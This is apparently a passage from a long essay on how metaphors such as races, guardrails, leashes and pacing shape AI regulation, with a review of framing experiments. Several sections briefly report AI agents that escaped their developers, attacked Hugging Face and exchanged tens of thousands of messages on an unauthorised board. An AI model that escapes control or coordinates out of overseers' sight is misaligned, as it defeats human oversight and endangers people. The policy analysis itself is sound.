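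Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee that the results were extraordinary. By 2000 the United States had recorded five straight years of historic highs in productivity gains and investment growth. He added that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one had since become more than 50 percent larger.

The light touch probably helped, because American internet companies could grow without asking permission or fighting lawsuits over every post. But the five good years began about when Congress passed the first of these laws, and the tax law came halfway through them. If the history of electric factories is any guide, much of the gain came from computers that firms had bought earlier and were finally learning to use. Cruz also attributes America's lead over Europe partly to shale oil and gas, which had nothing to do with internet policy.

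The 1990s weren't free of rules either. The 1996 act that Cruz praised contains Section 230, under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post. If somebody lies about you on a website, you can sue the person who wrote the lie but usually not the website. Without this protection, a site with millions of users could hardly have let their posts appear before checking them all.

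Congress wrote Section 230 when the web was a few years old, and the law still applied when social media companies served billions of people. Senator Dick Durbin remembered it as protecting the industry "for a period of time", but Congress never gave it an expiry date. Ball's warning about early rules that last too long therefore applies as much to rules that protect companies as to rules that restrict them.

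### "We acted too slowly with social media"

Two years before Cruz spoke, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI with Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. It opened with an AI imitation of the voice of the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reading remarks written by ChatGPT that warned of "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". Blumenthal disclosed afterwards that AI had produced both the voice and the words.

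Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and wanted it to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus said, "We acted too slowly with social media", and that many unfortunate decisions had been locked in. Senator Chris Coons said, "We cannot afford to be as late", because the consequences of AI would be orders of magnitude greater. Durbin recalled that the government's instinct with online platforms had been to get out of the way, and said, "I don't wanna repeat that mistake again."

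Senator Lindsey Graham described what Section 230 could mean for a family. A mother calls a company three times to say that bullies on its app are tormenting her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but she gets no answer. The child kills herself, and the family can't sue.

This argument assumes that an earlier law would have been a good one. Congress considered a law in 2006, when the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies restrict children's access to social networking sites. Its supporters were worried about sexual predators, and Facebook hadn't yet launched its news feed. The Senate never passed the bill. It might have protected some children, but it would have done nothing about how companies choose what to show people, which is a large part of what senators complain about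 now.

A better early law might simply have let independent researchers study the platforms' data. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, partly because companies have kept so much of that data private. Coons told the witnesses that Congress had struggled to give researchers even this access.

Altman objected to the comparison, saying "this is not social media" because a person uses ChatGPT alone to make something and can check the result before anyone else sees it. He admitted that the result could still spread through social media. His objection was about what kind of rules to write, and at the same hearing he supported a licensing agency for powerful models. By 2025 he and other executives were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, which Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* calls a notable shift. The difference between chatbots and social media can't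 explain the shift, since he had already pointed out that difference while asking for regulation.

Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which he credited with spreading knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. He thought that "the answer has not yet been written". Soon afterwards, in his opening statement, Altman said that AI could be "a printing press moment". Hawley was asking whether AI would be good or bad, but his two comparisons also imply very different timescales. Printing took decades to disrupt Europe, while the first atomic bomb dropped on a city destroyed it in a day. Someone who hoped for a printing press but thought a bomb was possible would have to prepare for the bomb first.

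### Web, superhighway and cyberspace

People argued over metaphors for the internet before they used it as an analogy for AI. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on three names for the internet. A "web" sounds like something that grew by itself, with no centre for a government to regulate. An "information superhighway" sounds like a road that the nation pays for and the federal government polices. "Cyberspace" could be a new frontier outside existing law, or another territory where states enforce property rights.

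The names "highway" and "frontier" also suggest different times to introduce laws. Engineers settle a highway's rules before anyone drives on it, whereas settlers reach a frontier before the sheriff does. Maas thinks the term "frontier models", now used for the most advanced AI systems, may suggest a wild space with little organised oversight.

But the names didn't settle the policy. Vice President Al Gore did much to popularise the "information superhighway", yet his administration decided that private companies should lead. California's SB 53 has "frontier" in its title, yet it regulates frontier models. Maas gives a stronger example of a metaphor shaping policy. The American military treated cyberspace as a domain of war, like land or sea, and later created a Cyber Command. But the military also had practical reasons to defend its networks, whatever it called them.

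Comparisons may matter more in court, because judges routinely extend old laws by analogy. Section 230 may partly protect a chatbot's maker if judges decide that the chatbot is like a search engine, but the maker may have to pay for harm the chatbot's words cause if they decide that it writes its own content. Marcus drew this distinction between reproducing and generating content at the hearing. A court could settle the question without waiting for Congress, although usually only after somebody has been hurt.

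### The two records side by side

| Timing assumption | Electricity | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Date of harm | Shocks and fires came within a few years; changes to factory work took decades | Bullying and abuse came early; other effects became clear, or became disputed, years later |
| Speed of spread | Only as fast as crews could string wires, and a fault usually stayed local | A company can change what billions of people see with one update |
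| Prior warning | Obvious, such as a burnt house or a dead lineman | Scattered, and hard for outsiders to check |
| Reversibility | Owners can rewire a house, but a city can't easily give up its grid | A company can undo an update in a day, but habits and business models last |
| Cost of acting early | Low for wiring rules, high for delaying electric power itself | Fewer new services, limits on speech, or a law aimed at the wrong danger |

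Neither technology threatened a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, so neither record can supply *H* for the disasters that Christiano and Tegmark fear. For lesser harms, the better comparison depends on the harm. AI may well take as long as electricity did to change how companies organise work, which would give governments time to watch what happens to jobs before they rewrite labour law. A chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice is closer to social media, because a company can release it to millions of them overnight and outsiders may take years to find out what it told them. A law that opened the company's safety records to researchers would be worth passing before anyone knew how bad the advice was.

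## Races, guardrails, leashes and brakes

Electricity and social media are comparisons for AI itself. Other common metaphors describe the competition to build AI or the rules that might govern it, and these also carry assumptions about timing.

A race has rivals, a finish line and a prize for whoever finishes first. Two people can agree that AI will transform the world within five years, but the one who thinks of its development as a race may conclude that the urgent job is to build it. That person may then see rules as a handicap that should wait until the race is over.

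The White House's July 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, began with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Its first policy was to remove red tape. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said "We can put guardrails", without saying which, and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.

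That last point has some merit, because a country that is well ahead has more time for safety testing than one that is level with its rival. But it justifies hurrying only if the leader later uses some of its lead for safety, which a government that counts every delay as a loss will never do.

The race metaphor can also support regulation, depending on who is racing. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers wrote that protecting the public had become more urgent "as the AI labs race to create ever more powerful AI systems". One government can impose the same rules on all of these companies, whereas no government has authority over both countries in the race Trump describes.

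"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the race ends. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances stop mattering. If there is no finish line, a country that slows down this year can still compete next year.

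The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute mathematically modelled a two-player race. Each player's behaviour depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and whether the prize exists. Trump's slogan implies the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement.

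Suppose, with invented numbers, that going faster raises a country's chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent, but also raises its chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 10 percent. Going faster is then worthwhile only if losing control is less than twice as bad as winning is good. The slogan makes winning sound like the best possible outcome, but leaves out how bad losing control would be.

### Is it an arms race?

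Most scholars who have considered the question think competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy, rather than a particular weapon. A country whose hospitals use AI to improve diagnosis benefits even if its rival's hospitals do the same, whereas a missile is valuable mostly for what it does to a rival. Many researchers therefore prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that military uses of AI could produce a real arms race.

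The objection is correct, but changing the name doesn't remove the rivalry. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). In one model that Hatz reviews, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can sometimes increase the risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

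Talking about an AI race may also help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which treated the rhetoric as a danger separate from the race itself. If American leaders say that whoever comes second loses everything, Chinese leaders have a reason to speed up even if they weren't racing before. The Americans can then point to China's speed as proof that their warning was right.

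China's reaction to a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this worry. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down, but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. This is weak evidence that words cause races, since both countries were already investing heavily and Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. But a country is unlikely to welcome a slowdown proposed by a rival who promises to stay ahead.

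Amodei has tried to put the race metaphor to better use with what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means competing over safety, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to join, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

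He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. That is a bad trade-off if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate, as thezvi thinks they are.

### Guardrails and leashes

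Politicians across the political spectrum say that AI needs guardrails. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that this is usually the wrong metaphor. Engineers put a guardrail beside a road whose route they already know. The legal equivalent is a fixed rule that bans an activity, such as facial recognition, or tells developers exactly how to do it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets requirements for the statistical properties of some training data.

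Coglianese and Crum object to the guardrail metaphor because nobody knows AI's route in advance. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, for example, a model can still discriminate by learning from postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban may also make this discrimination harder for the developer to notice. A guardrail protects drivers without anyone supervising it, so the metaphor also suggests that officials can stop overseeing AI once they have written the rules.

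Coglianese and Crum prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore while somebody holds the other end. The legal equivalent is "management-based regulation", which requires each company to manage the risks of its own systems but lets it work out most of the details. People must oversee the systems throughout training, testing and use. Coglianese and Crum still accept some fixed tests. For example, a car's braking system should pass the usual braking test whether or not it contains AI.

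Legislators can put up a guardrail only once they know where the cliff is. They already know this for a few dangers, so they needn't wait to ban AI systems that help people make pandemic viruses. For most other dangers, they would have to learn more first. A leash can come earlier, because the law can require supervision of AI systems before anyone knows what they will do.

An early law doesn't necessarily give early protection, though. California's wildfire safety plans were management-based regulation too, and the early ones were poor.

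The leash metaphor also doesn't specify who holds the leash. In Coglianese and Crum's proposal, the AI company does, but the company may itself be eager to push ahead. The government therefore has to supervise the company, and it needs enough experts to notice when the company's control over its AI becomes lax.

One of their own examples shows how this can happen. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her correctly, and the backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum use the crash to illustrate the variety of AI's harms, and they do insist on a firm grip on the leash, but it is hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works.

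A leash must also be strong enough to hold the dog. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that hundreds of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person about five working weeks. Human supervision would have been far too slow without help from other software or a guardrail, meaning a barrier that works without anyone watching. A government might therefore reasonably want a leash on AI systems in general and guardrails around the few things no agent should reach.

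### Brakes and pacing

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people inside AI companies began asking for measures that would slow AI development. The guardrail metaphor doesn't cover such measures, because a guardrail doesn't slow a car down.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had 1,224 signatures. The letter, which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Common Dreams overstated the request when it described the letter as calling for an international body that would set guardrails to slow AI down.

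In the terms used earlier, the signatories want to shorten *L*, the time it takes to get a rule working, before anyone knows *H*, the date of unrecoverable harm. This helps explain why Dean Ball could sign, although he had opposed most early regulation. By then he worked at OpenAI. He said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

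Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would close immediately. He has a point about how the letter describes the danger, but a demand to close the bridge would probably have lost the support of people like Ball.

Amodei signed the letter too, and on 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking companies to slow down now. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He was describing a long *L* as the problem. By September he was also trying to move *H* further away.

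The Associated Press reported that Amodei wanted the industry to "put the brakes on", but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A driver controls only their own brakes and can use them to stop the car. Pacing is closer to the period after a crash in a motor race, when all the drivers follow a pace car and may not overtake until the track is clear. Amodei wants a similar arrangement that gives extra time for safety research without losing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

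A pace car works because race officials control it and punish anyone who overtakes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning and about to go public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected an attempt to hold back newer rivals. He told companies frightened of their own models to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

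Sacks is right that one company can slow down alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra. By December a version of Astra was one of the strongest models on the market, so the pause evidently didn't ruin the company. But Holland & Knight warn that if several companies agree to slow down together, American competition law may treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. Amodei therefore wants the government to consider waivers. If Congress does nothing, existing law will still discourage the companies from braking at the same time.

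Agreement with China would be harder still, partly because each side would have to check the other's speed. Amodei suggested an eventual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on the Cold War treaties that limited missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The limit needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Someone who thinks it is too early to slow down could still want work to start on ways of measuring that speed.

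In November Amodei proposed a simpler limit for American law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

If each model builds its successor, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most about four to six generations a year, and a wait of 14 days allows 26. The 14-day wait would barely slow a company that takes six months over each generation, but it would cut a company whose AI could build a successor in a week to a third of its former speed. "Speed limit" is therefore a fair name for the rule, since it mostly affects companies that are moving very fast.

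Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't see Anthropic's pause. The company chose both the original date and the new one, and it decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could check some of this, but they can't make the company wait longer than it wants to, as a law could.

### Getting the speed back

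A driver who brakes unnecessarily can accelerate again and lose only a little time. Whether an unnecessary slowdown in AI development would be as easy to recover from depends on how people use the time and whether rivals overtake them.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when many people called for one, would have wasted the time, because studying that period's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, slowing down for a month is more useful now than it was then, and might be more useful still next year. But waiting for the most useful month is risky for anyone who can't see how near the danger is. A pause in 2023 could also have been used for work that was already possible, such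 as writing laws and training inspectors.

Amodei would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his essay, reports that he would slow down only if this lead is protected, including by refusing to sell China advanced chips. This view treats the lead as a budget, so a country with a six-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be ahead.

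ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US has more room to slow down than its current lead suggests. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and smuggle in American chips. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of that help. The argument weakens if Chinese companies start making more of their own discoveries.

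ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if computing power is limited. If American companies instead kept building at full speed and delayed each release for safety tests, they might lose nothing, because their rivals would have fewer new models to copy. Someone who believes in the race would find this policy easier to accept. But it would do little about accidents inside the companies. For example, about 95 percent of the agents that escaped in July were running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

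## Does the wording change support for regulation? The experiments

Someone who hears AI called a grass fire may want laws sooner than someone who hears it called a race, or the metaphor may make no difference. To find out, researchers give people texts that describe the same situation in different words and compare their answers.

The best-known of these experiments are about crime and climate change. The ones about AI mostly compare messages that differ in more than their imagery. Few experiments on any subject measure urgency, meaning how soon people want action. Most measure how worried people are or which policy they prefer.

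### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students at two Californian universities to read a paragraph about Addison, an invented city where crime was rising. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 a year to more than 500, and then wrote what Addison should do.

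Of the students who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences. Among those who read about a virus, 56 percent did, and the rest wanted to look for causes or improve schools and the economy. This pattern matches what 28 other people said they would do about a real beast and a real virus. They would hunt down the animal, but find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

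Hardly any of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them. When asked to underline the part of the report that mattered most, 3 percent chose the metaphor and most chose the crime figures.

Later experiments used online samples of Americans. Changing only one word, from "a beast" to "a virus" ravaging the city, still produced a gap of 71 to 54 percent. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect.

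The metaphor may also have to come early. When it opened the crime report, 40 percent of the beast group wanted to look further into police or prisons, against 22 percent of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people fit later information into a metaphor they have already heard. If so, calling AI a grass fire would work better at the start of a speech than at the end. However, this evidence comes from comparing two experiments with fewer than 200 people each.

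These experiments measured the kind of policy people wanted. They did not measure urgency, since a city could start hiring police or improving schools on the same day. They also mainly compared the two metaphors with each other, so it is hard to tell how much either one changed people's answers compared with a report without a metaphor.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that said only that crime was a problem. It reports one experiment with 253 Dutch people and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. Participants ranked five measures against crime, and their score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the version without a metaphor. None of the four experiments found an effect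 of the metaphor.

Reading about crime changed people's views, whatever the wording. In the two experiments that also asked for those views beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Without the plain version and the earlier question, someone could easily have attributed that change to a metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. Steen and colleagues had counted these programmes as enforcement, as the original researchers had. People rated them at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement).

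Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted neighbourhood watch as reform, and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. With this coding, 34.0 percent of the beast group put an enforcement measure first, against 29.6 percent of the virus group. Under the old coding of the same data, the virus group had put enforcement first more often. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason to recode the answer, but the result isn't very solid, because its direction depends on how that one answer is classified.

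Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group, so the metaphor changed the choice of about one reader in thirteen. In 2011 they had described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the parties differed by 22 points, almost three times the effect of the metaphor.

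### Ninety-one experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical message, which excluded the 2011 crime study.

The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Across all the experiments, *d* was 0.11. Suppose we pick at random one person who read a metaphor and one who read a plain message. If answers follow a bell curve, the person who read the metaphor will be more persuaded about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if metaphors had no effect.

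Metaphorical words alone had an even smaller effect, with a *d* of 0.04. The effect was 0.22 when a comparison shaped the whole message, whether or not it used metaphorical words. For example, a news story about who is ahead in the polls presents an election as a race even if the word "race" never appears.

By the same logic, an article about whether American or Chinese AI models are ahead may do more to make readers think of AI as a race than a politician who calls it one. But the researchers found that messages of this kind had only about half as much effect on science and education topics as on other topics (0.11 compared with 0.23).

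Metaphors changed beliefs, such as how threatening something is (an effect of 0.29), more than attitudes, such as support for a policy (0.10). The experiments showed no reliable effect on what people intended to do, such as vote, though only ten measured this. A fire metaphor might therefore convince somebody that AI's dangers spread quickly without much increasing their support for regulation.

Even these estimates may be slightly too high. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, and smaller experiments tended to find larger effects. Both patterns would appear if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results, although the difference between journals and other sources could be due to chance.

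We also can't tell from an average what a particular metaphor will do. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) reports three experiments with an invented newspaper opinion piece, which urged the United Nations to send troops into a conflict between two fictional countries. In the first experiment, the piece said that an entire region would be "trapped" (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" (a fresh metaphor) or "involved" (plain wording) in war. The three versions differed in several such words. Readers then rated their agreement with sending troops from 1 to 7.

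| Participants | Average agreement, familiar metaphors | Average agreement, fresh metaphors | Average agreement, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | 5.65 | 5.36 | 5.27 |
| 301 | 5.47 | 5.59 | 5.61 |
| 608 | 5.38 | 4.89 | 5.36 |

The differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. The third repeated the second with more people, and the researchers had published their plan for it in advance. Fresh metaphors reduced agreement in the third experiment by about half a point compared with plain wording. This effect, a *d* of roughly 0.36, is three times the size of the average that Brugman and colleagues found, and it works against a writer who wants agreement.

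Ahrens and colleagues still conclude that fresh metaphors help readers with new topics. In the second and third experiments, people who found the wording novel tended to like the text more, and people who liked the text tended to support the policy. But someone trying to win support for sending troops should care more about the half-point loss than about these correlations.

### War, race and urgency

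One climate experiment did measure urgency. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. Depending on the version, the article described these efforts as a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply dealing with the issue. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* reports that 3,000 Americans took part online. It also reports that the war version described the country as trying to "combat" excessive energy use, while the race version used "go after".

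People who read the article with a war metaphor saw more urgency and more risk than those who read the version with a race metaphor, and were more willing to change their own habits. Those who read the plain version tended to fall in between. So a campaigner who switched from plain language to a war metaphor would probably gain less than the comparison between war and race suggests.

Flusberg and colleagues also varied whether the goals for cutting emissions stressed the near or the distant future. The war metaphor produced more urgency than the race metaphor in both cases. This is the best evidence here that a metaphor can make a problem feel more urgent without changing the dates, as calling AI a grass fire would have to do.

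The war and race metaphors differ in more than timing. The researchers suggest that war reminds people of death, destruction and the consequences of defeat. Readers may have wanted faster action because climate change seemed worse, not because they thought there was less time. They also reported how urgent it felt to reduce emissions, not when Congress should start work on a law.

The result for "race" may not apply to AI at all. In the article, the country was racing against climate change. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz say this frame encourages people to see climate change as an adversary to defeat. In the AI race, the adversary is another country or company, so an experiment would have to test whether people felt an urgent need for rules or for faster development.

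The Conversation also describes an experiment that compared climate change to a disease, explaining that both often get steadily worse, are hard to reverse, and respond best to treatment of the cause. People who read this were more likely to accept the scientific account of climate change than people who read a different analogy or none. The first two similarities are about timing, but the experiment measured agreement with the science, not views on when to act.

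Renaming the problem looks less promising. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, in *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?*, ran a national experiment in the United States that measured concern and perceived urgency. "Climate justice" generally got the lowest ratings among Democrats, Republicans and everyone else. When people didn't know a term, they generally expressed less urgency and less support for climate policy. The researchers recommend familiar terms and doubt that new ones are the key to action. Campaigners who warn about AI "misalignment" may have the same problem if their audience doesn't know the word.

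### Pandora's box without the box

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). One group read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some people say it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither.

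The experiment is weak evidence about metaphors because it compared a hopeful claim with a frightening one, both in fairly literal language. The researchers call the frightening claim a "Pandora's box" frame, but the text shown to participants mentioned neither Pandora nor a box.

It measured support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and not banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the frightening one, a *d* of 0.17. People who read neither averaged 2.50, which wasn't reliably different from either group's average.

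The statements may still have had an effect compared with saying nothing. Each group's average differed from the neutral group's by about a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, and this one had fewer than 510 per group.

Some participants also saw pictures of Siri and an Amazon speaker, of friendly robots, or of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement and saw Siri and the Amazon speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening statement and saw the killer machines.

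None of these questions was about when to regulate AI. Someone can support public funding for AI research and also want safety rules by next month.

In another early experiment, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) gave Americans different messages about an arms race between the United States and China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most of the messages had little effect. But agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent among people who read a warning about the dangers of an arms race. They were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible.

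This result complicates the worry that talk of an arms race encourages one, because readers who learn why a race is dangerous may want less of it. But the warning included an argument as well as a metaphor, so we can't tell from this result how the words "arms race" affect an audience when a speech presents winning as the goal.

### Fear, hope and a child in charge

A master's student at Oxford tested how the tone of a message about AI extinction risk affected 1,200 Americans. Fearful messages made the risk seem most serious. All the emotional messages increased support for regulating AI compared with a control group, but hopeful ones increased it most, partly because they made people think regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

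Support for a pause is the outcome in these AI experiments that comes closest to measuring urgency, since few people would want a pause unless they thought the extra time would be useful soon. But a pause is also a strict policy, so fear might have made people want tougher action rather than earlier action.

These results suggest that a story in which fire burns the whole grassland would mainly frighten people, and might make them want to stop AI development. A story in which somebody clears a firebreak in time might build more support for regulation, because it shows a rule working. This is only a guess, since the experiment varied the emotion and not the metaphor.

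The parable of the girl in the dry field also has a character to care about, which may matter as much as the fire. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics. Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, which the researchers think explains the difference.

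If a parable about fire worried people more than a technical report did, the girl in the parable might be the reason, rather than the fire metaphor. A fair comparison would include her in both versions, perhaps as a young engineer warning about AI in the technical report.

Noah Wilson tested an explainer built on Ajeya Cotra's analogy between humanity and a child who inherits a large company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who is pretending. After about three minutes of reading, 52 percent of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

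Those figures are weak evidence, because Wilson had no control group and didn't ask for people's views beforehand. He asked them afterwards how much the text had changed their minds, and anybody who has just read a warning about AI can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The sample was also small. A hundred people read one of four texts, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives.

Of the other three texts, one described experts' concerns, one explained how AI systems can take goals too literally, and one told a story about gradually losing control. The story had the highest average effect, but the differences among the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. The pilot therefore gives no evidence that the analogy was more persuasive than the description of experts' concerns.

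*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* used a better method for measuring change. It surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw news articles or videos about extinction risk. But it measured awareness of the risk, which is weak evidence that someone wants a law by a particular date.

A frightening message may change survey answers without leading people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about extinction will not build the public movement needed for strong AI policy. This is compatible with the Oxford results, because ticking a box in favour of regulation is much easier than going to a meeting about it. It also fits Brugman and colleagues' finding that metaphors change beliefs more reliably than intentions.

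### Verbs that give machines minds

Some metaphors are so ordinary that people often don't notice them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give the example of writing that ChatGPT "says" Paris is the capital of France. The verb can suggest a speaker who means something. They argue that such language affects how people understand AI systems and which roles people allow those systems to have.

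Describing AI as a person could make regulation seem more or less urgent. People who think of AI as a helpful colleague may see little need for rules, while those who think of it as a schemer may want them immediately. An experiment would have to specify what kind of person its wording suggests.

Changing the verbs may also have less effect than one might hope. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape, though nobody had told them the shapes had intentions. A chatbot that answers in fluent sentences gives people far more reason to imagine a mind, however carefully a newspaper describes it.

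### How to test a fire metaphor

None of the experiments described here used fire as a metaphor for AI. The closest evidence is the comparison of war and race metaphors for climate change, which involved a different problem and different metaphors. These studies therefore don't prove that calling AI a wildfire makes people want faster regulation.

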